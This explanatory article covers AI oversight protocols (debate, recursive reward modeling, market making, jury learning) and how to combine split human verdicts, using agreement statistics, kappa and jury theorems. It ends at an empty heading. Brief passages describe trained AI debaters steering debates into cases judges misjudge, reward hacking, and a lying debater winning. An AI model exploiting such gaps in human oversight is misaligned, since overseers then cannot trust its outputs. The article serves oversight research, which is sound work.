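# What AI oversight protocols should do when the human judges disagree

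## How human verdicts are used in AI oversight

Developers train and check AI systems partly by asking people to judge what the systems produce. A person reads two answers and picks the better one, or reads a single answer and marks it right or wrong. Developers then use the verdict to train the system or to decide what happens to the answer. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided. Most of these methods still end in a human verdict, usually from one judge. When several judges look at the same case, they often disagree, and the procedure's designers have to decide what to do about it.

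### Why people judge AI work

Some tasks can be checked automatically. For example, a computer can run a program against test cases or check a formal proof. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), verifiable rewards based on such checks are one of the main drivers of recent progress in software engineering, mathematical research and other skilled work.

Most other work has no such test. Whether a summary is fair or a business plan is good depends on what somebody wanted, and Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that this person often understands it only implicitly. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, say the same of human values, which they think are too complex for simple rules. Their starting point is therefore to ask people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better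 than another, fit a model to the answers, and train the AI system to do well by that model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human annotators evaluate a system's outputs, the developer uses their evaluations to train a *reward model* that scores outputs, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, also find human judgements at every other stage, from choosing the data to auditing the system and supervising it while it works.

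All of this assumes a competent judge. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They note that yes-or-no answers are an exception, because they are no easier to check than to produce unless an explanation comes with them. The assumption can also fail for more practical reasons. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues say in *Human-AI complementarity* that the difficulty grows as people give AI systems more complex work.

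Suppose a judge has to say whether an AI system's three-page summary of a 400-page technical report is accurate. The judge can easily check any one sentence against the page it came from, but finding out what the summary left out means reading the report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. If the judge approves the summary without reading the report, training rewards whatever won the approval. This can go wrong even if the system has no intention to deceive because, as Irving and Askell observe, a system trained on human answers might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

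### Where the verdict enters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems receive a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and names the winner. If the question is whether a summary of a 400-page document is accurate, one system might maintain that it is, while the other replies that it misstates the main finding and quotes page 212. The first might answer that page 230 corrects page 212, and so on until the dispute narrows to something the judge can check. The judge sees only the extracts that the debaters choose to reveal, so the procedure must guarantee that the extracts are genuine. The game is zero-sum, and each system trains to maximise its chance of winning, so the verdict serves as a reward. Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than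 refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test for each setting. They also expect human time to run short, in which case a model trained on many human verdicts would predict the judge's decisions and score most debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes debate training on mathematical problems, with a weaker AI judge in the human's place, and warns that tasks with value judgements or ambiguous correctness may behave differently.

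*Recursive reward modeling* also helps the judge, by giving them assistants. A user gives feedback on the work of a first agent, A₁, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and A₁ trains on the reward model's scores. A₁ then helps the user evaluate A₂'s work on a harder task, and in general agent Aₖ₋₁ helps evaluate Aₖ. Leike and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft in full would take too long, so assistants help the user judge the novel by extracting the plot, checking the grammar and summarising how the characters develop. The human verdict at each level becomes a label for that level's reward model. The three-page summary could be one form of this assistance, in which case the verdict at the next level depends on it.

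*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) borrows from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. One model, the market, predicts what a human will think about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, looks for an argument that will shift the prediction as far as possible. The market might start at 0.8 that the human will call a summary accurate, fall to 0.4 when the adversary cites a table the summary omitted, climb back to 0.6 after the next argument, and settle there. The human then reads all the arguments and gives a final answer. The procedure scores each of the market's predictions against that answer, much as an event's outcome determines what a share pays. The adversary is rewarded for moving the market's prediction, so the human's verdict affects it only indirectly. After training, the developer keeps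 the market and discards the adversary. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) ran a simplified version with the same AI model in both roles and scored it against the answer keys of standard tests, so no person gave a verdict on any argument.

Jury-style oversight uses verdicts from many people. Ordinarily, several annotators label each example, a majority vote merges their labels into one, and a classifier trains on the result. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps each annotator's labels separate and trains a model to predict how each of them would label something new. The person who runs the classifier chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance six men and six women. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their votes on a new comment, repeats the draw many times and combines the outcomes. The human verdicts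 serve as training labels tied to particular people, and the predicted verdict is used to make a decision, such as whether to classify a comment as toxic. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. A jury of living people who all judge the same case needs no model of its members, and its verdict can be used in any of the ways described above.

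### One judge in the description

Except for jury learning, these procedures use one judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that if single judges turn out to believe whatever they want to hear, a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may do better. Leike and colleagues confine themselves to "aligning a single agent to a single user" and treat how to combine different users' preferences as out of scope. Hubinger's proposal uses one human throughout.

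Cost is one reason to collect only one verdict per case. Suppose a developer wants verdicts on 100,000 cases and each takes twenty minutes. One judge per case would take about 33,000 hours, and seven per case would take about 233,000. The money spent on seven judges per case could instead pay for single verdicts on 700,000 cases.

Irving and Askell give a different reason for writing about aligning AI to an individual rather than a group. They say the problem is already hard for one person. Yet in their account, how well debate works depends on how good that person is as a judge. They think debate amplifies a judge's strengths and biases. A judge who can follow arguments they could not have devised, and who drops a bias once somebody points it out, will reach better answers than they could alone. But a judge who welcomes any support for what they already believe will become more biased, because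 skilled debaters will supply it. This suggests that debate works only above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell present the threshold as an intuition and do not know whether most people are above it.

Because of that uncertainty, they propose experiments to test how well untrained people judge, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether practice helps. They model these on forecasting research, which found that some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals and do better still in teams. So they also ask whether teams of judges could succeed where individuals fall short. The simplest arrangement they consider is majority vote, though they suspect that discussion or peer review might work better. They warn that voting can turn weakly good judgements into strong ones but can also make weakly bad judgements worse.

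One of their informal trials shows how the second outcome could happen. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who picked the lying debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Six more judges with the same misunderstanding would have produced a unanimous wrong verdict.

Much of this is still open seven years later. UK AISI wants researchers to work out how to pool several raters' responses, how to weight them by confidence, and how to use discussion before rating. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that existing debate experiments rely on a single judge per case. Their own experiments include panels of seven AI judges whose starting beliefs split 4–3.

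When only one judge reviews each case, disagreement still exists but is harder to see. In RLHF, different annotators often judge different outputs, and the developer fits one reward model to all their judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) treats this as an aggregation problem, the kind studied in voting theory. If four out of seven annotators would call a summary accurate and the developer asks one of the seven at random, the dataset will record "accurate" with probability 4/7, about 57%, and either way will omit the other answer.

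Theoretical work on debate leaves some room for variation in human answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same British institute, represents the human as a function H: X → ΔY, which assigns to each question in X a probability distribution over the answers in Y. A 4–3 split among seven judges looks like seven draws from a nearly even distribution. But the distribution alone does not show whether all seven are unsure and might answer differently tomorrow, or whether four would always give one answer and three the other.

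### Seven judges and one summary

Suppose seven judges see the 400-page report and its summary, and each independently decides whether the summary is accurate. Four say it is and three say it isn't, and there is no known correct answer to check them against.

The protocol's designer could accept the majority of four out of seven and return "accurate", or require a larger majority. The designer could let the seven judges discuss the summary before they give a final verdict, or send the case to more judges, better judges, or a longer procedure. The protocol could also return no verdict, which Irving and Askell consider a usually safe fallback. In a market, the designer could base the payout on the split, so that a prediction of 4/7 earns more than a confident prediction either way. The designer could also train a model on the split, using a *soft label* that records four sevenths for "accurate"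 and three sevenths against.

### A training label or a decision

Which of these is sensible depends a good deal on what the verdict is for. It may be one of a hundred thousand labels in a training set, where it shifts a reward model very slightly. Or someone may be about to act on this particular summary, such as a regulator who will use it to decide tomorrow whether to approve a chemical plant.

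*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related distinction from the researcher Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage, and high-stakes if a few worst-case actions matter. Let ρ be the most damage any single decision can do, and let k be the delay before the developer retrains the system. The setting is low-stakes when ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If the training objective is perfect, a system that keeps learning while in use will fall short of an aligned system by at most an amount of order ρk√T over T steps. The average shortfall per step is then at most of order ρk/√T, so a hundred times as many steps cut that bound to a tenth. This averaging does not help the regulator, because she has only one step.

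Errors in training average out only in part, because the condition about a perfect training objective is hard to meet. If judges of summaries make random mistakes in one case out of five, the correct label still appears four times as often as the wrong one across thousands of similar summaries, and a reward model can learn to prefer accurate summaries. But if judges consistently miss one kind of mistake, such as a figure copied correctly from the wrong table, every summary with that mistake is labelled "accurate", and more labels of the same sort reinforce the error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes this contrast in terms of the function H: more sampling can overcome noise, but where H is systematically wrong, the protocol has to find different questions to ask.

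Training can make gaps in human judgement matter more. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Even if judges are wrong on only 2% of the questions that ordinarily come up, trained debaters might steer most debates into that 2%.

The regulator makes a single decision, and a mistake would have serious consequences. A moderation classifier, by contrast, makes thousands of small decisions, and its occasional errors are tolerable, much like errors in a training set, provided they do not all affect the same people.

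For a training set, a developer who meets a 4–3 split can reasonably take the majority's label or record the division, and spend the remaining money on new cases. The main risk is that the three dissenters have noticed a kind of mistake that the other four always miss, which would then recur throughout the data. The regulator, however, has good reason to ask the three what they found before she relies on the summary, because another day and two specialists cost little compared with a wrongly approved plant.

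## Why judges disagree and how to tell the causes apart

When the regulator asks the three dissenters what they found, she may get three different answers. One judge misread a sentence and would now approve the summary. Another found a table on page 212 that contradicts the summary. The third rejects nearly everything an AI system writes. On another panel, a dissenter might think that "accurate" also covers what a summary leaves out. Another might agree with the majority about every fact but still think it wrong to omit a small risk to people living near the plant. These disagreements all look the same in the record of votes, but only some have a right answer for the protocol to find.

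### Five causes of a split

The judge who misread a sentence made a random error. The case has a right answer, and the same judge would probably reach it on another day, so collecting more verdicts will usually reveal it.

The judge who found page 212 knows something the majority doesn't. This question also has a right answer, but the minority has it, and four more judges who skip page 212 would only add to the majority that is wrong. Differences in skill have the same effect when only a few judges can follow a technical argument. The protocol has to share the information with the other judges or identify the better judges.

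A judge who distrusts all AI writing is biased, because something other than the case at hand pushes their verdicts in one direction. The summary is still either accurate or not, but the panel's verdict now depends on how many such judges it happens to include. A larger panel drawn from the same population would not remove the bias, because it would include about the same proportion of biased judges.

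Judges can disagree without any of them making a mistake if the question is ambiguous. Suppose they are asked whether a summary is accurate, and every sentence in it is true but it omits a main finding. The answer is yes if "accurate" means free of false statements, and no if it also means complete. The question has no right answer until somebody chooses one of these meanings.

Finally, judges may agree on the facts and on what the question means but still differ in values, for example over how much an omitted risk matters. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have true answers, but even if they do, a protocol has no independent way to check them. It therefore cannot treat either side's verdict as an error, and its designer has to decide whose judgement counts and how much.

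*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reviews several similar lists from research on data labelling. One list of causes includes the annotator's opinions, unclear or difficult material, and changes in the annotator's state of mind over time. A later one adds mistakes and imprecise instructions. Lists that group everything personal under "the annotator" don't separate biases from values. This distinction matters for oversight because a protocol should correct a judge's biases but doesn't have the same justification for correcting their values.

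Real disagreements mix these causes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They recorded the researchers discussing their differences, and an AI model then sorted 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty. Confusing text accounted for 6%, and uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its prompt for 5%. So about half the disagreements had a right answer in principle, although nobody could look up how well an untried technique would work. None of the named categories is bias, which is unsurprising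 because people rarely attribute their verdicts to it.

### How often judges disagree

For TASTE, ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, four of them on each prompt. Baig and colleagues checked whether researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same proposal. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts in each occupation to compare an AI system's work with a human professional's, without telling them which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. In HealthBench, also from OpenAI, physicians decide whether a chatbot's answer meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), human reviewers judged from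 records of AI agents at work whether the agent had done anything unsafe.

| Source | Question for the judges | Judges per case | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues, first verdicts | Which research proposal is better? | 4 | 53% |
| Baig and colleagues, final benchmark | The same, on selected pairs | 4 per prompt | 77% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Whose work is better, or is it a tie? | 3 | 70.8% |
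| Borgohain and Mariathas | Does the answer meet this medical criterion? | Usually 2 | 77.5% of cases unanimous |
| *BARC-Bench* | Did the agent act unsafely? | 3 | 93.3% |

Agreement is highest where the question is most precise. In *BARC-Bench*, a written rubric listed the harmful actions for each task, but the reviewers also saw an AI judge's verdict on each case, which may have increased their agreement. The 53% in TASTE is barely better than chance. The researchers reached 77% by keeping only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, so this figure applies to cases chosen for being clear. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

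The other two figures also need careful interpretation. GDPval counts a tie against a win as half an agreement, so graders who chose at random among the three options would score 56%. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians. That range must come from a different calculation, because a dataset with about two graders per case and 22.5% of cases split implies agreement above 75%.

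These figures are averages over many cases, and a 4–3 split is much more divided than any of them. Borgohain and Mariathas measure division within a case as the share of pairs of judges who disagree, 2ab/(n(n − 1)), where a judges say yes, b say no, and n is the total. For the seven judges this is 2 × 4 × 3/(7 × 6), or 57%, the highest value possible with seven yes-or-no verdicts.

### Why 80% agreement can mean little

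Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. Suppose two judges, A and B, each review the same 100 summaries, and most summaries are accurate:

| | B: accurate | B: not accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| A: not accurate | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Judges A and B agreed on 80 of 100 summaries, but each rejected ten and they never rejected the same one. If B had approved 90 summaries at random without reading any, they would have agreed on 82 on average.

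Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that control robots respond to risks, uses it to compare judges. Let pₒ be the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, pₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. If each judge had approved 50 summaries and they had still agreed on 80, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa 0.6. The cases in *EmbodiSafety* are almost as evenly balanced. After its two experts settled their differences on 300 of the responses, they had passed 144 and failed 156.

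HealthBench is less balanced, because physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The physicians were unanimous on 77.5%, so kappa is only about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas report a similar result for three AI models that sorted the grading criteria by type. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa was 0.43.

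Neither number shows why the judges disagree. Tired judges and judges with opposed values can produce the same table, so a designer who wants to find the cause must change something about the judges or the question and see whether the verdicts change.

### Asking again, rewording and adding information

The simplest test is to give each judge the same case again later. If all seven are close to undecided, each approving with probability 4/7, a judge's second verdict will match the first only 51% of the time. If their views are settled, every verdict will repeat. Matching verdicts rule out random error as the explanation, provided the judges are not just remembering their earlier answers. The test can't separate the other four causes, because a well-informed judge and a biased one may be equally consistent.

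Rewording the question can show whether its ambiguity caused the disagreement. The designer could replace "Is the summary accurate?" with "Is every statement in it true?" and "Does it leave out a main finding?" If all seven judges now agree on both, the ambiguity of the original question caused the split. If some judges change their verdicts between two wordings that mean the same thing, they probably had no settled view.

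Giving the judges more information tests whether they disagree because some know more than others. If the four who approved change their minds after reading page 212, the dissenters knew more. HealthBench offers indirect evidence about how often this might happen. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of its conversations by type of uncertainty. Where context was missing or the wording was unclear, the odds of a split were 2.55 times those in conversations without uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were about the same as without uncertainty (1.01 times), perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

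This suggests that filling gaps in a case would prevent some splits, but not many. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also only compared existing cases, so they didn't test whether supplying the missing context reduces disagreement. They found little else that predicted a split. A model given features such as the answer's length and the criterion's wording did only slightly better than chance.

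Detecting bias in some judges requires comparing their verdicts across cases, since a biased judge should lean the same way repeatedly. In HealthBench, differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. So harsh and lenient graders caused few of the disagreements. This check could miss a physician who is too lenient only about one topic, such as herbal remedies, because the leniency would nearly vanish in an average over all their cases.

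### Letting the judges talk

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested which disagreements judges can resolve by discussion. They recruited 316 online workers for two tasks: deciding whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, and deciding whether a sentence stated that a person lived or died in a certain place. For the second task, written guidelines defined the right answer. Workers first judged alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three with one dissenter, and each group discussed the case by text chat in two rounds. Afterwards each worker privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved if everyone chose the same label. Because some workers dropped out, the analysis covers 206 groups of three that began split 2–1 and 102 pairs that began split 1–1.

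Groups were less likely to resolve a disagreement when members attributed it to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. The odds of resolving a case were about one-ninth as high when everyone in the group blamed taste as when no one did. This is what one would expect if ambiguity and differences in values persist after discussion. But the workers named the cause after they had talked, and some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it. Disagreements about sarcasm were also no harder to resolve overall than factual ones, which counts against treating resolution as a sign that a case had a right answer.

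A group could also agree on the wrong label after discussion. Among the resolved cases with a known answer, groups were right more often when members had cited missing context and less often when they had said the case needed expertise. Discussion can pass on a detail that one member noticed, but it can't supply expertise that no member has.

The experiment also had two small control groups: 24 workers who reconsidered their verdicts alone, and 26 who reconsidered after seeing how others had voted. Neither group became detectably more accurate, while the workers who discussed their cases did. With so few workers in the controls, Schaekermann and colleagues could have missed a modest gain, but their result suggests that exchanging reasons helps judges more than taking a second look or seeing a tally of votes.

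The effect in TASTE was more mixed. The study compared each verdict with those of two researchers from a different discussion pair. Agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it among strongly confident verdicts, but fell from 53% to 49% among all verdicts. The rise could easily be chance, since it rests on about 70 pairs of proposals at each stage. Discussion may have helped the confident researchers, but it did not bring the researchers as a whole closer to colleagues outside their pair.

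Discussion can also change the question for later cases. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a system that picks out cases where disagreement is the main source of uncertainty. Participants explain the criteria they used, then write a guideline for similar cases. The seven judges might write that a summary is inaccurate if it omits any finding listed in the report's conclusions. This would remove an ambiguity, but it might also impose one answer where the judges differ in values, so the designer should check whether it does.

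### Verdicts with no preference behind them

All these tests assume that a judge has a view to uncover. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false in RLHF. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and that some give almost unrelated answers when asked again months later. Others form a preference only on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues say developers should find out whether annotators' responses express preferences before working out how to combine them. If judges split because their answers don't express preferences, it would be a mistake to treat the split as a clash of values.

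Their evidence comes from two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, the researchers found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 pairs, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

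The figures support a weaker claim than "often". Four fifths of the repeated PRISM ratings were within 15 points of each other, as were 71% of the ratings on equivalent PluriHarms requests. The researchers also selected 44 PRISM cases in which identical content had received conflicting ratings, and attributed 57% of them to the absence of any preference. That 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. They also used the content of an exchange to decide whether a preference was plausible, so their finding that trivial content goes with missing preferences is partly a result of how they classified the cases.

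A rating can also change without changing the verdict. One person gave a rating of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. Both ratings are above the midpoint.

Ghafouri and colleagues have a better argument, which is that inconsistent annotators can change the majority verdict. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests. The inconsistent annotators had rated requests as less harmful on average, so their errors did not cancel out. Part of this difference may arise simply because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

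If each of the seven judges has a one-in-ten chance of answering differently tomorrow, a four-to-three majority will reverse about 26% of the time, so it would make sense to ask them again before reading much into the split. The question about the summary still has a right answer even if the verdict is unstable, because whether a figure matches page 212 doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. The critique is strongest for questions about harm, tone or political balance, where the judges' preferences are what the developer is trying to measure.

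Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating and rewording questions also misses differences in how annotators interpret a word. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". To detect these differences, the developer has to ask annotators what they understood by the word, or compare how different groups of annotators use it.

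### An error that every judge shares

Every test so far starts from a split or a judge who wavers, so none would catch a mistake that all seven judges miss, such as a figure copied from the wrong table. The judges would approve the summary again a month later or under a different wording, and they would have no disagreement to discuss. More time would help only if somebody happened to check the right table. Even if the judges all miss mistakes like this in many summaries, raw agreement and kappa may both be excellent.

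*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* concludes that direct training on human feedback is not enough for tasks that are hard to supervise, because people can approve work that is wrong. Several of the limits on human supervision that Voudouris and colleagues list, such as limited attention and expertise, can affect a whole panel at once. The judges' errors are then correlated, so a larger panel would add little. The TASTE benchmark has the same limitation. It counts a model as correct when it matches the researchers' preferences, so a model with a perfect score would repeat any misjudgement the researchers share.

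A designer needs evidence from outside the panel to look for errors that the judges share. The designer can, for example, plant mistakes in some of the summaries and count how many get past all seven judges. This would show that the judges miss errors like the copied figure if the designer thought to plant one, but it wouldn't reveal a kind of mistake that the designer would also miss.

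## Counting votes: majority rule, thresholds and weights

The simplest response to a 4–3 split is to accept the majority's verdict. If the question has a right answer, a designer can calculate how often a majority will be right and how strongly a particular split supports the majority's verdict. Both calculations depend on how often each judge is right and how often the judges make the same mistakes, which designers rarely know.

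### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result on groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the theorem assumes that every judge has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, a larger panel is more likely to be right than a smaller one (comparing only odd-sized panels, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows.

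For an odd number n of judges, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where each term is the probability that exactly k judges are right. Take judges who are each right 60% of the time. Three of them are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so their majority is right 64.8% of the time. With seven judges the figure is 71.0%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, though, a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time.

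Judges may not be independent even if they never talk to each other. Anything that influences several of them at once, such as shared evidence or a hot room, will make their errors correlate. Dietrich and List write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this is arguably true of every court case, because all the jurors see the same evidence. Judges of a debate are in the same position, since they all read the same exchange.

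Suppose four summaries in five are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 80% of the time. The fifth relies on a misleading table, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Overall, each judge is right 70% of the time, and Condorcet's formula gives 87% for a majority of seven. The true figure is 80%, because the majority is right about only 13% of the misleading summaries. Even a very large panel would stay near 80%, since extra judges make the majority more likely to be wrong about those cases.

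The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between independence and competence. Once the evidence is held fixed, the judges may well err independently, but if that evidence is misleading, they are no longer mostly right. Dietrich and Spiekermann's book chapter *Jury Theorems* gives a weaker condition under which larger panels still do better, though without approaching certainty. The condition is that the judges' accuracy on a randomly chosen case is at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.

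### What one split shows

The 71% for seven judges is an average over all the ways they might vote. A designer who already has a 4–3 result needs to know how likely these four are to be right. If they are, the probability of the votes was p⁴(1 − p)³, and if the other three are, it was p³(1 − p)⁴. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of p/(1 − p) in favour of the majority. In general, h judges against k give odds of

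(p/(1 − p))ʰ⁻ᵏ,

provided that both answers were equally likely before anyone voted. Only the margin h − k matters. When p is 0.6, each extra vote in the margin multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Split | How often seven judges produce it | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 48% | 60% |
| 5–2 | 34% | 77% |
| 6–1 | 15% | 88% |
| 7–0 | 3% | 94% |

A 4–3 split is no better evidence than one judge's verdict, because three votes on each side cancel out. The panel reaches 71% overall only because wider splits are better evidence.

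In *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, List (2004) derives the surprising result that a vote of 507–493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12–0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, find this suspect, because a vote that close suggests the judges found the case hard, so each judge's chance of being right (p) was probably low.

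They therefore treat p, the probability that a judge is right, as unknown, with every value between one half and 1 equally likely before the votes are counted. On that assumption, a single judge is right with probability 75%, the majority in a 4–3 split with probability 64%, and the majority in a 51–50 split with probability 54%, although the margin is one vote each time. A 7–0 majority is right with probability 99.6%. This assumption suits oversight better than a fixed p because a designer seldom knows how hard a new case is.

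The calculation also has to include what the designer knew before the vote. Suppose 90% of a system's summaries are accurate, and seven judges who are each right 60% of the time vote 4–3 that one of them is inaccurate. The odds that this summary is accurate fall from 9:1 to 6:1, so it is still 86% likely to be accurate.

Judges may also be better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose they approve 90% of accurate summaries but reject only 60% of inaccurate ones, because mistakes are easy to miss and false alarms are rare. An approval then multiplies the odds of accuracy by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while a rejection divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Starting from even odds, a summary that four judges approve and three reject is only 11% likely to be accurate. If nine summaries in ten are accurate, that probability rises to about 52%. List proves that the margin alone does not determine the answer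 in such cases, and Romeijn and Atkinson note that the odds can even favour the minority.

### Judges of unequal skill

When judges differ in skill, the same reasoning shows how much each vote should count. If judge i is right with probability pᵢ, their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each vote gets the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

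and the side with the larger total wins. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule is right more often, provided that the judges are independent and their skills are known.

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of log 9, or about 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets log 1.5, or about 0.41. A judge at 50% gets a weight of zero, and a judge below 50% gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

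One judge who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five opponents who are each right 60% of the time, because the single judge's odds of 9 are higher than the opponents' combined odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. Even so, the single judge is only 54% likely to be right in this case. A sixth opponent at 60% would reverse the decision, because 1.5⁶ is about 11.4.

Suppose the panel of seven has one judge who is right 90% of the time and six who are right 60% of the time. In a 4–3 split, the side with the better judge is 90% likely to be right if it is the majority and 80% likely if it is the minority.

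A simple majority of these seven judges is right 79% of the time, while the best judge alone is right 90% of the time. With the log-odds weights, the vote is right 90.1% of the time, barely more than the best judge alone, because the other six can overrule that judge only when they all agree. *Are two better than one* gives the condition for three judges: a simple majority beats the expert if the other two together have more weight than the expert. Two judges who are each right 60% of the time meet this condition only if the expert is right less than 69% of the time.

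### Estimating skill without known answers

A designer could measure skill by giving the judges test questions with known answers, but the estimates are rough unless the test is long. A judge who gets 18 out of 20 right appears to be 90% accurate, but a judge who is only 75% accurate will do at least that well in about one test out of eleven, and deserves only half the weight of a 90% accurate judge. The designer could instead use the judges' stated confidence, or how well they predict each other's votes, but those are only indirect evidence of skill.

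In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that needs no known answers, only a set of cases that all the judges have reviewed. It can begin by treating the majority verdict on each case as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each judge makes each kind of error, and uses those estimates to calculate new probabilities for the right answers. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing.

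A simple case shows how agreement can reveal skill. Assume that judges A and B err independently and are equally good at recognising both answers. If a is the share of cases on which they agree, then

2a − 1 = (2p_A − 1)(2p_B − 1).

With a third judge, C, there are three such equations and three unknown skills. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Then (2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C. The equations also have a second solution, in which all three judges are worse than chance, so the designer has to assume that most judges are better than chance.

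The method can give badly wrong results when judges share errors. Suppose that B and C are each right 60% of the time but always vote alike, while A is right 90% of the time and errs independently. A agrees with each of them in 58% of cases, and B and C agree in every case. Solving the equations then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, because the method counts agreement between B and C as evidence of skill even when both are wrong.

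In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to the verdicts of nine AI judges whose errors were strongly correlated. On one set of questions, the method was right 70.7% of the time, against 72.0% for a simple majority. On another it was right 89.5% of the time, against 88.7%, and on two more it made almost no difference. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers gained at most 0.2 percentage points.

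### The effective number of votes

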